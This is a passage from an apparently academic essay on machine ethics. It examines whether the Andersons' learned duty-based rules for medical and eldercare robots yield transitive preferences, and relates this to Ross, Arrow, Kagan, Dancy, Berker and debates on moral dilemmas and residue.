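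### Three actions in a circle

A clash between two clauses at least shows up when someone checks the pair in both directions. A cycle doesn't, because each pair in it has a clear winner. Consider three actions with these scores for two of the eldercare robot's duties, and equal scores for the other five:

| Action | Stay ready | Do good |
|---|---|---|
| X | +2 | −1 |
| Y | −2 | +1 |
| Z | 0 | 0 |

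X might be charging a nearly empty battery, Y running a helpful errand that would drain it, and Z something that affects neither duty.

- X is preferable to Y. It is four points better on readiness and two points worse on doing good, and clause 9 accepts a loss of two on doing good for a gain of at least three on readiness.
- Y is preferable to Z. It is one point better on doing good and two points worse on readiness, and clause 4 accepts a loss of up to three on readiness for a gain of at least one on doing good.
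- Z is preferable to X, for the same reason and by the same margins.

No clause accepts any of these comparisons in reverse, so Liao and colleagues' reply does not apply. The rules prefer one action in each pair, and these preferences form a cycle.

The robot's choice would then depend on the order in which its program lists the actions. Suppose the program keeps the best action so far and compares it with the next one on the list. If the list is X, Y, Z, the program keeps X over Y, then replaces X with Z, so the robot does Z. The order Y, Z, X leads it to do X, and the order Z, X, Y leads it to do Y.

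Liao and colleagues' system for justifying choices also has this problem. They set out to prove that an action can come first in an ordering exactly when the robot can defend it by argument. Their proof assumes that the first action in an ordering is preferable to every later one. This is false for the ordering X, Y, Z if each action is preferable to the next but Z is preferable to X. If all three actions also score +1 on some other duty, each passes the system's initial filter, but the argument for each is defeated by an argument for another. No argument is left to defend any of them, so the robot can't justify any of the three.

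It is not known whether the robot's decision tree ever produces such a triple. None of the three published tables contains one. Anyone who has the tree should be able to check easily, since ten yes-or-no perceptions allow at most 1,024 situations, each with 20 possible triples of the six actions.

### Why small losses add up

The cycle has a general cause. A learned rule looks only at differentials, so one can describe it completely by the set of differentials it accepts. Call the set *S*. Action *a* is preferable to action *b* when *a* − *b* is in *S*. For any third action *c*,

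*a* − *c* = (*a* − *b*) + (*b* − *c*).

If the rule prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, the differentials for both pairs are in *S*. Transitivity requires their sum, which is the differential between *a* and *c*, to be in *S* too. The rule is therefore transitive only if *S* is closed under addition, meaning that *S* contains the sum of any two of its differentials, provided the scales allow a gap that large.

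Clause 4 breaks this condition. It accepts (−2, +1), a loss of two on readiness for a gain of one on doing good. Two such steps add up to (−4, +2), the gap between Y and X. No clause accepts a loss of four on readiness for a gain of two on doing good, so the rule allows the robot to run down its battery that far in two steps but not in one.

The three simpler comparison rules cannot have this problem. If two differentials each have a positive weighted sum, so does their total. If one action dominates a second and the second dominates a third, the first dominates the third. Strict priority also avoids the problem, because the highest-ranked duty on which either step makes a difference also decides the whole comparison. The problem can arise when a clause has a bound below zero, which sets the largest loss the clause allows. The bound applies to each step separately, so the total loss over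 several steps can exceed it.

GenEth could test for this while it learns. It would add up the bounds of each pair of clauses, including each clause with itself, replace any total below the scale's minimum with that minimum, and check whether some clause accepts the result. The eldercare rule's ten clauses make 55 sums. If no clause accepted a sum, the ethicist would know which combination of trade-offs to re-examine. The test would catch the fault in clause 4 but wouldn't show how to fix it.

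### Two verdicts that are enough for a clash

One might blame the learner for choosing poor bounds. But two of MedEthEx's four verdicts already cause trouble for any rule that compares differentials, whatever its bounds. In the chemotherapy case, the preferable action's differentials for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy are (+2, +2, −2). In the antibiotic case they are (−4, −4, +3). Now take four actions:

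1. (+2, +2, −2) is preferable to (0, 0, 0), because the differentials match the chemotherapy case.
2. (0, 0, 0) is preferable to (−2, −2, +2), because they match it again.
3. (−2, −2, +2) is preferable to (+2, +2, −1), because they match the antibiotic case.

If preference is transitive, (+2, +2, −2) is preferable to (+2, +2, −1). But the second is better on autonomy and equal on the other two duties, so it dominates the first. A rule that matches both verdicts and depends only on differentials must therefore violate either transitivity or dominance. The sum behind this result, (0, 0, −1), also ruled out positive weights earlier, but this result is more general because it holds whether or not the rule adds up scores.

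Anderson and colleagues have a partial defence, because two of the four actions can't occur in their dilemma, where autonomy never scores 0 or −2. But taking the steps in a different order gives (0, 0, 0), (−2, −2, +2), (+2, +2, −1), (0, 0, +1), and only the first of these is impossible. The middle two are the real options in the antibiotic case. The team also planned to try the rule on other dilemmas with the same three duties, where an autonomy score of 0 would be ordinary.

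### Ways to restore an order

The easiest fix is to stop sorting and use the rule only where there are two options. This works for MedEthEx but not for a robot with six actions, and the driving rule shows that a rule of this kind can fail even on a single pair.

Rescaling works better. On the stretched autonomy scale, where accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores +4, the chain of four actions ends at (+2, +2, −3), which is worse than the first action, as it should be. A weighted sum, which always gives a transitive order, can then fit all four verdicts. However, it requires measuring the duties in a common unit, which learned rules were supposed to avoid.

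A rule could also depend on more than differentials. Suppose it requires a health worker to accept any fully autonomous refusal, meaning any action with an autonomy score of +2, and uses differentials only in other cases. The second step of the chain then fails, because (−2, −2, +2) describes accepting such a refusal and (0, 0, 0) does not. This fits the reason Anderson and colleagues gave for their verdict, which concerned the patient's right to decide rather than the size of a gap. But the best defence of the Andersons' odd zero points was that only differences between scores matter, which isn't true under this rule.

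The 2014 wording can also be read in a way that makes it true. Any relation can be extended to a transitive one by counting an action as at least as preferable as every action it can reach through a chain of comparisons. X, Y and Z can all reach each other, so they form one class, and the robot may do any of them. This gives the classes that Anderson and Anderson describe, but it discards the rule's result that X is preferable to Y. Under MedEthEx's rule, it would put all four actions in the chain above into one class, even though one of them dominates another.

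### Ties, incomparability and parity

The Andersons and their colleagues have described the lack of a preference in different ways. The 2013 paper treats neither of two actions with equal scores as preferable, and holds that the rule shouldn't apply to them. The 2014 and 2015 papers refer to actions with equal preference, and Liao and colleagues refer to having no justification for choosing. These descriptions aren't equivalent, and philosophers distinguish at least three relations that could hold between two options when neither is better.

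Tied options are equally good, so any improvement to one, however small, makes it the better option.

Incomparable options don't stand in any such relation. Andersson and Hsieh (2021), in *Incommensurable Values*, give the example of choosing between studying to become a lawyer and studying to become a philosopher, where neither choice seems at least as good as the other. Incomparability is easy to confuse with incommensurability, the lack of a common measure. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, says philosophers have used "incommensurability" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Values can lack a common measure and still be easy to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes what James Griffin calls trumping, where any amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another. Ross ranks virtue above pleasure in this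 way.

Ruth Chang proposes that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good, a relation she calls parity. Erik Carlson's *Parity Defined in Terms of ...* lists some of her possible examples: Mozart and Michelangelo as artists, careers in accounting and skydiving, and a Sunday afternoon spent at a museum or hiking in the woods. Carlson thinks she argues carefully for such cases but gives only a sketchy account of what parity is.

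Adding a third action to the example of the driver and the person ahead tests whether a clash is a tie. The new action is a clumsier swerve that scores 0 instead of +2 for preventing harm and is otherwise the same as the original swerve. The original swerve is preferable to the clumsier one, and no clause supports the reverse. Leaving the driver in control clashes with both swerves, by the same two clauses. If it tied with the clumsier swerve, the original swerve would have to be preferable to it, but those two actions clash. A clash is therefore not a tie, and it would be a mistake to class clashing actions as equally preferable.

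That leaves incomparability and parity, and nothing in the rule separates them. Chang's case for parity uses a chain of small changes. She argues that if two items are comparable, a slight change to one of them in a single respect should leave them comparable. *Parity and Comparability* objects that this principle begs the question, since it leaves very little room for incomparability. Under the driving rule, staying in lane wins outright if swerving does nothing to prevent harm, but one more point for preventing harm produces a clash. Chang's principle would make that clash a case of parity, but someone who rejects the principle can call it incomparability.

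Neither description seems right for the Andersons' rules. Nobody thinks that keeping to a lane and saving a person's life are on a par, or beyond comparison. The rule gives no verdict because no ethicist supplied one. The eldercare rule has a different kind of gap, where no clause applies in either direction. If one action keeps a commitment that another breaks (+1 against −1) but is one point worse on minimising harm, and they are otherwise equal, the rule prefers neither. This is close to the conflict between a promise and an accident that Ross began with. A program that returns "neither is preferable" ought to report whether the scores are equal, two clauses clash or no clause applies, because there is little reason to pick at random unless the scores are equal.

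Parity can still cause trouble inside a single duty. The weak point is the phrase "no worse" in the dominance rule. Brian Hedden shows that a principle worded this way, applied to people instead of duties, makes "better than" cyclic if parity exists. Suppose that for a child a music lesson and an art lesson are on a par, and that making either of them a little longer improves it but leaves it on a par with the other. You can teach two children in four ways:

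| Plan | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Art | Long music |
| 2 | Long music | Music |
| 3 | Music | Long art |
| 4 | Long art | Art |

Each plan is better than the next for one child and no worse for the other, and plan 4 is better than plan 1 in the same way. Hedden proposes requiring "at least as good" instead of "no worse", because when two options are on a par, neither is at least as good as the other. Whole-number scores leave no room for parity, since any two numbers on one scale are equal or one is larger. A designer who scores both lessons +1 for beneficence has therefore treated them as tied when they are on a par.

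### Whether "better than" must be transitive

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have argued that the relation "worse than" can itself run in a cycle. A slightly milder pain that lasts many times longer seems worse than a year of agony, and a pain that is milder and longer again seems worse still. After enough of these steps, the pain is a faint ache that lasts for an immense time. If "worse than" is transitive, the ache is worse than the year of agony, which most people find impossible to believe. Rachels and Temkin accept the judgement about each step, and that the agony is worse than the ache, so they reject transitivity.

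The eldercare rule has the same structure. At every step it permits a modest loss on one duty for a gain on another, but it does not permit the large loss that the steps add up to.

John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what a comparative means, so "better than" can't go round in a circle any more than "taller than" can. Others deny one of the judgements. Perhaps one of the steps is false, even if nobody can say which, or perhaps people can't imagine an ache that lasts for thousands of years. These replies seem stronger to me because the judgements come from unusual cases.

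The last reply has some force, since the argument relies on comparing durations that nobody has experienced.

Even if Rachels and Temkin are right, their argument is little help to the Andersons. It would mean that the claim of transitivity is wrong about ethics as well as about the rules, and that any program that sorted actions by preference would sometimes misreport the preferences. The robot's cycle also comes from bounds that the learner chose, not from any ethicist's considered judgement.

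### Duties as voters

Cycles are an old problem in voting, and the comparison with duties is a natural one. Suppose three duties rank three actions as follows:

| Duty | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | P | Q | R |
| Beneficence | Q | R | P |
| Non-maleficence | R | P | Q |

Two of the three duties favour P over Q, two favour Q over R, and two favour R over P, so ranking the actions by a majority of duties gives no consistent order.

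In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a method must turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one complete and transitive ranking. It must also rank one option above another whenever every voter does, and rank each pair using only the voters' rankings of that pair. The only methods that meet these conditions have a dictator, a voter whose every strict preference becomes the group's.

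Each way of comparing actions by their duties avoids the theorem by breaking a different one of its assumptions. Dominance leaves many pairs of actions unranked. Strict priority makes the first duty a dictator. Duties, unlike voters, have no claim to a fair share of influence, so the only objection to strict priority is that it gives the wrong answer for some of the four patients. Weighted sums use the sizes of the gaps between scores, which rankings leave out.

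Amartya Sen later showed that Arrow's result still holds when voters report the sizes of the gaps between options, meaning how strongly they prefer one to another, as long as nobody can compare one voter's gaps with another's. Weights provide that comparison between duties, and the bounds in a learned rule provide a rougher one, since clause 4 specifies how much readiness the robot may lose for one point of good to the patient. The eldercare rule therefore already uses more information than Arrow's theorem allows, so the theorem doesn't make its cycle unavoidable. A weighted sum of the same scores would have put X, Y and Z in order.

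## Whether a duty weighs the same in every case

A weighted sum puts actions in a consistent order because each duty adds to the total separately. If beneficence has a weight of 3, one more point of beneficence adds 3 to an action's total, whether the action keeps a promise, breaks one or involves none. Learned rules are less restrictive, because how much a gap on one duty matters can depend on the gaps on the other duties, but not on anything else about the situation. Some philosophers doubt that moral considerations work in either way.

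### Kagan's additive fallacy

Moral philosophers often test whether something matters by changing it and keeping everything else the same. James Rachels, the father of the Stuart Rachels who doubts that "worse than" is transitive, used this method in 1975 to argue about euthanasia. As Brown (2020) recounts in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, one man sets out to drown his cousin and does so. Another man has the same plan, but finds his cousin already drowning and stands by. The argument then goes like this:

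1. The two cases differ only in that the first man kills and the second lets someone die.
2. The two men act equally badly.
3. If the difference between killing and letting die mattered in itself, it would make one case worse than the other in every pair like this.
4. So the difference doesn't matter in itself, and it can't make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia.

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, attacked the third step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan thinks this step relies on the additive assumption that an act's moral status is "the net balance or sum" of the separate effects of individual factors. Suppose a death counts −10, a wicked motive −20, and killing rather than letting die a further −5. A man who kills from a wicked motive totals −35, and a man who lets someone die from the same motive totals −30. If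 factors add up, the same gap of 5 appears in every pair of cases that differ only in this way, so a single pair with no gap shows that killing contributes nothing.

Kagan's first objection is that other pairs support the opposite conclusion. Suppose one driver runs over a stranger because swerving would wreck his car, and another lets a runaway lorry hit a stranger because blocking it would wreck his car. The first driver seems to act far worse. By the reasoning Rachels applies to his own pair, this would prove that killing is worse than letting die, which contradicts his conclusion. The inference must therefore be faulty, unless one of the pairs is badly matched.

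Kagan also asks why the factors should add up rather than, say, multiply. Suppose killing doubles the badness of a death, from −10 to −20, but self-defence multiplies the badness by 0. Pushing a murderous attacker off a bridge then scores 0, and so does letting him fall when he slips. The difference between killing and letting die doesn't affect the score in this pair, though it matters a great deal in other cases. Anyone using the contrast method needs some reason to rule out multiplication, although Kagan's question doesn't show that morality works that way.

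MedEthEx's learner similarly generalized beyond its evidence when it left beneficence out of the clause it drew from the chemotherapy case. The clause fit the training cases without beneficence, but beneficence could still make a difference in other cases.

Keeling proves in *A dilemma for reasons additivity* that some patterns of verdicts don't fit any sum of fixed weights. In an example from the philosopher John Horty, heat and rain are each a reason not to go running, but together they are a weaker reason, because rain makes the heat easier to bear. Suppose you should run when it is both hot and raining or when it is neither, but not when it is only one of them. Score each condition +1 if present and −1 if absent, and let *h* and *r* be their weights. Staying at home when it is only hot requires *h* − *r* to be negative, and staying at home when it is only raining requires *r* − *h* to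 be negative, but it is impossible for both to be negative.

Keeling doesn't think this example refutes addition. A defender of addition can say that the real reason not to run is discomfort, and that heat and rain matter only because they cause it. Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, likewise defends addition by starting from things with value in their own right. A designer who scores discomfort can handle Horty's runner by addition, but must first know that discomfort is what matters.

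### Dancy's holism

Kagan's criticism concerns how factors combine. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy also argues that a consideration can be a reason in one situation and a different reason, or no reason, in another. He calls this holism about reasons. Berker (2007) gives a standard example in *Particular Reasons*. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to her, but it may be no reason at all if she stole it.

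In Dancy's terms, the theft is a disabler: it stops the borrowing from being a reason, but need not be an opposing reason itself. Dancy's disablers, intensifiers and attenuators correspond to the undercutters, amplifiers and attenuators in Alcaraz and colleagues' model. The model has no counterpart to reversal, where something that usually counts for an action counts against it.

Suppose a caller says she is collecting for a hospital and you promise her £100, then learn that the hospital doesn't exist. Your promise doesn't seem to give her any claim to the money, even if you made it as a solemn oath. Dancy's description, that the fraud disables the promise, fits this better than saying that the promise still counts but is outweighed by the badness of rewarding fraud. If the promise still counted, a solemn oath should give her a stronger claim than a casual "all right", just as it would give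 an honest collector.

But a believer in general duties can also reply that the duty was only ever to keep promises made without deception. On this view, deception does not disable the duty, because the duty never applied. The particularist, who doubts that morality rests on general principles, will answer that the duty needs further exceptions for threats, for promises to do something monstrous, and so on. The two sides then disagree about whether the list of exceptions ever ends.

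Pleasure taken in cruelty may be a case of reversal. In Berker's example, Tyler tortures a cat for fun. If his pleasure still counted slightly in the act's favour, torturing the cat with delight would be slightly better than torturing it with indifference. If the cruelty merely disabled the pleasure, so that it counted for nothing, the two would be equally bad. Most people would probably say the delight makes it worse, which supports reversal, though perhaps it makes Tyler a worse person rather than making the act worse.

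*Ethics without reasons?* objects that the reasons in Dancy's examples are not ultimate. Returning a borrowed book matters because it gives someone back what is hers, which explains why the theft affects the reason to return it. The paper adds that it is hard to imagine the suffering of a non-rational being counting in favor of the action that causes it. Berker notes that Dancy has conceded that a "privileged few" reasons may be constant, probably including the deliberate infliction of undeserved pain. Piller (2006), in *Particularism and the structure of reasons*, accepts that reasons vary but thinks that principles governing a weaker relation explain the variation. If Piller is right, a designer could still hope to find those principles.

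### Fixed directions and varying weights

Ross's position lies between a fixed set of weights and Dancy's holism. On what Berker calls a plausible interpretation, breaking a promise always counts against an act, but how heavily it counts varies from one situation to another. On this reading, Ross accepts what Berker calls weight holism but rejects valence holism, the view that the same feature can count for an act in one situation and against it in another.

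| View | Can a duty change direction? | Can its weight change between situations? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | No | No |
| Learned rule | No | Yes, but only with the gaps on other duties |
| Ross | No | Yes, and no general rule says how |
| Dancy | Yes | Yes |

The learned rules are closer to Ross than one might expect. In MedEthEx, a large benefit justifies trying again when a refusal may not be fully autonomous, but makes no difference when it is, so the weight of beneficence depends on autonomy. A greater benefit can never count against an action, however, because every clause sets only lower bounds on the duty differentials. Raising an action's score on any duty can't make it fail a bound it already meets, and it can't help the rival action, whose differential on that duty falls.

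Ross can deal with Tyler without saying that a duty counts for some acts and against others. In a later chapter of *The Right and the Good*, he says that pleasure is good unless something about it prevents this, such as being undeserved or coming from a bad disposition. The duty to produce good always counts in favour of an act, but Tyler's pleasure isn't among the goods anyone has a duty to produce. Someone scoring actions therefore can't score beneficence by pleasure alone.

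### GenEth's answer to conflicting verdicts

When two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth's user has to widen a scale or add a feature, as in the dialogue about medication reminders. Anderson and Anderson argue that if both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in some way the scores omit.

A holist can agree that if an act is right in one situation and wrong in another, the situations must differ in some way. But on the holist's view, the difference doesn't have to be another duty.

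Suppose an ethicist enters your promise of £100 twice, once to an honest collector and once to the fraudulent one. Paying scores +1 for fidelity and −1 for your family's welfare, and refusing scores the reverse. You should pay the honest collector but not the fraudulent one, so GenEth finds a contradiction. There are at least three ways to remove it:

| Repair | What it implies about the promise to the fraudster |
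|---|---|
| Widen the fidelity scale and score the honest promise ±2 | It counts, but less than an honest promise |
| Add a duty not to reward fraud | It counts fully, but another duty outweighs it |
| Score fidelity 0 whenever there was fraud | It doesn't count |

All three can fit both verdicts, but only the last expresses what Dancy means by a disabler. The last also resembles a proposal in *Benefits, Holism, and the Aggregation of Value* (2008) that you can work out how good a state of affairs is by adding up how good its parts are, as long as you evaluate each part *in situ*, in its actual surroundings. In GenEth, the ethicist could enter the 0, but its format for features and duties has no place to record that fraud was the reason, so the next ethicist might score the same promise +1.

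Because of this flexibility, verdicts cannot refute the general form of representation. In any finite set of cases, each case can be given its own feature, which scores +1 for the preferable action, −1 for the other and 0 in every other case. A rule with one clause per case, each requiring a differential of at least 1 on that case's feature, then fits every verdict. But the rule gives no verdict on a new case, so its perfect fit is of no use.

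Brown reaches a similar conclusion about additive value. Kant thought it better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. If happiness and virtue each had one fixed value, happiness couldn't make the first life better and the second worse. But Brown shows that if we carefully divide the wholes into parts that don't overlap, we can give the parts values whose sums agree with almost any evaluation of the wholes, including Kant's. Ross's duty of justice is a less technical example, since it concerns whether people's happiness fits their merit. A single score for that fit captures Kant's view, with a better fit always counting in favor.

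GenEth's ability to always find a new feature therefore doesn't refute holism. A better test would be for ethicists to fix the features and scoring instructions in advance and then judge new cases. If they soon stopped needing to add anything, duties would probably behave regularly in that area, while continued exceptions would support Dancy. The first of the six driving cases introduced three features, and the third added two more. The fourth and fifth needed only wider scales, and the sixth needed nothing new. This is weak evidence of regularity, but the Andersons chose the cases to illustrate their program.

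Holism is also less of a problem in a closed domain. MedEthEx has only 18 possible cases, so a complete list of verdicts would be enough even if the duties followed no pattern. Holism becomes a problem when someone applies the rule to a new dilemma.

### What weighing requires

Berker argues that the most radical holists undermine their own talk of reasons. They hold that a consideration can count for an action in one situation and against it in another, and that no finite formula describes how reasons combine. He compares this to a version of Newton's physics where the pull between two particles depends on every other particle, and no formula combines the pulls into a total. "The pull of this particle" would then have no clear meaning. The analogy is apt because Ross himself compared duties to forces.

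Holists deny that a reason must count the same way in every situation, so they can't define a reason as something that would settle the matter if nothing else were relevant. They also can't define it as something whose removal would make the action less right, because removing one consideration can change what the others count for.

The remaining option is to define a reason for an action as something that contributes to its being right. Berker thinks this makes sense only if the method of combining reasons is "quasi-additive", meaning that each reason makes a recognisable contribution and a reason in favour always helps. Suppose a reason against an action has a value of −2 and a reason for it has a value of 5. Adding them gives 3. Cubing the −2 before adding gives −3, so the reason against still counts against the action. Squaring it instead gives 9, which is higher than the 5 the action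 would score without the reason against. If two reasons against an action have values of −2 and −3, multiplying them gives +6, so together they count in its favour.

Learned rules meet the second half of this condition because their lower bounds keep each duty's direction fixed. Ross meets it too. Berker reads his remark about the greatest balance as suggesting that the duties' weights are simply added, with judgement supplying each weight in the situation at hand. Ross's view is therefore coherent, but it is little help in writing a program, because the addition is trivial and there is no rule for setting the weights.

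If weights vary without any pattern, the verdicts on the four patients give no information about a fifth, however well a rule fits the four. Learning from cases works only if the weight of each duty depends on things the program records. Particularists might prefer Berker's more drastic option of giving up individual reasons and saying that only the whole situation makes an act right or wrong. A program would then have no separate duties to score.

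### One manager and ten thousand shareholders

In Hooker and Kim's example, a company uses false testimony to send a manager to prison. To outweigh the benefit to others, the violation of her autonomy would have to score −10,001 when 10,000 people benefit but only −2 when one person does, even though the number of people who benefit seems irrelevant to how seriously her autonomy is violated.

The second score isn't needed for these two cases, since a constant −10,001 protects the manager in both. But that constant fails when 20,000 people benefit. If benefits add up without limit, any fixed penalty is too small for some number of beneficiaries. A weighted sum must therefore either allow her to be sent to prison when enough shareholders benefit or raise the penalty as their number grows.

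Under MedEthEx's first clause, an action is preferable if it scores at least 3 points higher on autonomy than the alternative, whatever the scores on the other duties. Suppose refusing to testify falsely scores +1 for autonomy and testifying falsely scores −2. The difference is 3, so refusing is preferable whether testifying would benefit one person or a million. None of the other clauses supports testifying, because each allows a loss of at most 2 points on autonomy.

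But the clause doesn't distinguish between raising the share price and saving 10,000 lives. If locking up one innocent person for a week also counts as a three-point violation, the clause forbids it even when it would stop an epidemic. Ross would not have accepted such a clause without exceptions, because he thought that punishing an innocent person could be right if a whole nation would otherwise perish.

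The verdict also changes abruptly at the threshold. A one-point advantage on nonmaleficence is enough to justify violating autonomy when the autonomy gap is 2, but no amount of harm can justify it when the gap is 3. Much therefore depends on whether someone scores a refusal as fully autonomous or slightly less.

The clause may not even protect the manager when other people's autonomy is at stake. Suppose framing her would keep several innocent colleagues out of prison. If the autonomy score covers everyone affected, framing her scores higher on autonomy, and the clause recommends it when the gap is large enough. To prevent this, the designer would have to score only the violations the agent commits, not those it fails to prevent.

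### Strength to require and strength to justify

The philosopher Joshua Gert argues that a reason can have two strengths. Its requiring strength is its power to make failing to act on it wrong. Its justifying strength is its power to make an otherwise wrong action permissible. Chris Tucker has developed this into a model with two scales, on which an action is permissible if the reasons for it have at least as much justifying strength as the reasons against it have requiring strength.

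Suppose you could run into a burning building to save a stranger, but would lose both legs. Going in and staying outside both seem permissible. If each consideration has only one weight, both are permissible only when the stranger's life and your legs weigh exactly the same. A second stranger inside should then break the tie and require you to go in, but arguably you would still be allowed to stay outside.

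With two strengths, the example is easy to describe. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Consideration | Requiring strength | Justifying strength |
|---|---|---|
| One stranger's life | 3 | 10 |
| Two strangers' lives | 6 | 20 |
| Keeping your legs | 1 | 8 |
| Keeping your shoes clean | 0 | 1 |

You may go in for one stranger because the stranger's life has a justifying strength of 10, and your reason to avoid the sacrifice has a requiring strength of only 1. You may also stay outside, because your reason to avoid the sacrifice has a justifying strength of 8, and the stranger's life has a requiring strength of only 3. With two strangers, the requiring strength rises to 6, so you may still stay outside. But if you would lose only a pair of clean shoes by saving one stranger, you must go in, because the shoes have a justifying strength of 1, which is less than 3. A single number for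 the stranger's life could not explain why it justifies such a large sacrifice but requires only a small one.

Knoks and Slavkovik find a cruder form of this limitation in reinforcement learning. A single reward signal can represent an action as good or bad in only one respect, but going for a run is both uncomfortable and good for your health. They expect reasons to be more than numbers that can always be added up. Separate duty scores keep the discomfort and the health benefit apart, but each score still has to measure both how strongly a duty requires an action and how strongly it justifies one.

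In the fire case, most people think going in is better, even though nobody has to do it. As Keeling notes, a simple sum can't represent an act that is morally best without being required, and Tucker's two scales can. The Andersons' rules have the same difficulty as a simple sum because their program learns only which action is preferable. A learned rule could make helping preferable when the sacrifice is small and have no clause that applies when it is large. Neither going in nor staying outside would then be preferable, and adding a second stranger wouldn't have to change this. But to represent going in as better and still optional, ethicists would have to give two verdicts on each case, which action is better and whether the other is permissible, and the program would have to learn a separate rule for each.

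## What an overridden duty leaves behind

A program that compares actions stops once it picks one, but the overridden duty may still call for something, such as regret, an apology or some way of making amends. Philosophers call this "moral residue". In Ross's example, you do the right thing by breaking an appointment to help at an accident, but you still have to explain yourself to the friend you kept waiting.

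### Compunction and amends

Ross wrote that someone who rightly breaks a promise feels "not indeed shame or repentance, but certainly compunction". Shame or repentance would suggest that the person had acted wrongly, while compunction suggests only that something counted against the act. Ross added that, besides this feeling, the person has a duty to make it up to the promisee somehow.

This fits awkwardly with his list of duties, where reparation rests on "a previous wrongful act", because breaking the appointment was right. Leaving a friend waiting might still call for reparation as a small injury, since a few pages later Ross traces that duty to "the infliction of injuries on others" without mentioning wrongdoing. Alternatively, making amends could be part of fidelity, as the next best thing to keeping the promise. Anyone scoring actions would have to choose between these readings, because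 the first puts the new duty under reparation and the second puts it under fidelity.

On both readings you owe the amends to your friend, not to people in general. Ross complained that Moore's theory neglects "the highly personal character of duty", because it treats other people only as possible beneficiaries. Another person may also be your creditor, your child or someone you made a promise to, and each of these relations is the basis of a duty. Ross considered replacing "prima facie duty" with "claim", a word the philosopher H. A. Prichard suggested, since a person you have promised something has a claim on you. He decided against it partly because a claim seems to need two people, which doesn't suit the duty to improve your own character.

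### Whether the defeated "ought" survives

The philosopher Bernard Williams drew a stronger conclusion from residue, that when two "oughts" conflict, acting on one does not cancel the other. In *Ethical consistency* (1965), he thought that moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. If you discover that two of your beliefs can't both be true and you give one up, nothing of it remains, whereas a desire you give up because you can't satisfy both may stay with you.

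One of Williams's examples is Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's play, who can sail to Troy only if he sacrifices his daughter. Williams thought that Agamemnon would do some wrong whichever he chose. *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason* (Fives, 2024) explains that Williams was arguing against modern moral philosophers who think the overridden demand disappears. On their view, if Agamemnon had rightly spared his daughter, he would have had no reason to feel guilty about the failed expedition. Williams's argument applies only partly to Ross, who thought that we have just one duty proper in such a case but still feel compunction about the other.

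In a real dilemma, you ought to do each of two things but can't do both, and neither requirement overrides the other. This is worse than a tie or incomparability, where you may do either, because you do wrong whatever you choose. Some philosophers argue that real dilemmas are impossible because they lead to a contradiction. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, gives the example of Mary, who has promised to meet one friend at the airport and another at a distant gym, both at seven.

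1. Mary ought to go to the airport, and she ought to go to the gym.
2. If she ought to do each of these things, she ought to do both.
3. She can't do both, and nobody ought to do what they can't do.
4. So it both is and is not true that she ought to do both.

Williams rejected the second step. He wrote of someone in Mary's position, "What he thinks is that he ought to do each of them." Beirlaen replies that Williams rejects too much, because if Mary had promised to be at the gym at seven and the airport at ten, she plainly ought to do both. He would keep the second step, but only for duties that a person can fulfil together.

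The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives another argument that doesn't use this step. If Mary goes to the gym, she doesn't go to the airport. If she ought to do something, she also ought to do whatever it brings about, so she ought not to go to the airport. But she also ought to go to the airport, and the same act can't be both required and forbidden. Someone who believes in real dilemmas has to reject one of these principles as well.

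Residue provides an argument on the other side. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in the Second World War who was torn between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, whose one consolation he was. Applied to him, the argument that Cholbi (2016) sets out in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal* goes like this:

1. The student can do either of two things but not both.
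2. Whichever he does, it will be rational for him to reproach himself.
3. Self-reproach is rational only if he has acted wrongly.
4. So he will act wrongly whatever he does.

The usual reply is that a bad feeling can be appropriate without any wrongdoing. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain, but she has done nothing wrong. Williams later described the thought behind regret as "how much better if it had been otherwise", words discussed in *The ‘constitutive thought’ of regret*. You can think that about a fire in a neighbour's house. Insisting that the student should feel remorse, and not just regret, assumes that he did wrong, which the argument was supposed to prove.

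Making amends doesn't show that you did wrong. A coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team instead of Belinda may still encourage Belinda and give her some tips. In Ross's example of the broken appointment, you owe your friend something even though you acted rightly and the choice was never hard.

This reply defeats the argument from residue, as Cholbi agrees, but it doesn't show that there are no real dilemmas. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes Sophie choose which of her two children will live, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. She has the same duty to each child, so her duty to one can't override her duty to the other. Philosophers who deny that real dilemmas exist say that she ought to save one child or the other, and does no wrong by saving either. The philosopher Lisa Tessman argues that some moral requirements are non-negotiable,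 because violating them causes a loss that nobody should have to bear and that no benefit can make up for. In her view, there is no right answer when two of these requirements conflict.

Fives raises a different objection, that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. Many defeated reasons give no cause for regret. If you take the train because it is faster, you needn't feel anything about the cheaper bus. For promises, Ross's point about claims seems to supply this explanation. You regret breaking the appointment because you gave a particular person a claim on you and then let her down.

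### Scoring the broken appointment

Stopping at the accident scored (−1, +2) for fidelity and beneficence, and keeping the appointment with the friend scored (+1, −2). Even if stopping wins, its vector still includes the −1, so a reader can see that fidelity counted against it.

But the vector doesn't show that you made the promise to Clara. If you had made the same promise to Dan, stopping would still score (−1, +2), but you would owe the apology to Dan. No rule that uses only the vector could determine whom you should ring. Adding a score for reparation wouldn't help, because it would be 0 for both actions, since you hadn't yet let anyone down when you made the choice.

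Learned rules use even less information, because their only inputs are the differentials, which for stopping are (−2, +4). An action that scores (0, +2) breaks no promise, but it has the same differentials if the alternative scores (+2, −2). The zero point matters for residue, because you owe Clara something only if you broke your promise, not if you merely did less for her than you could have.

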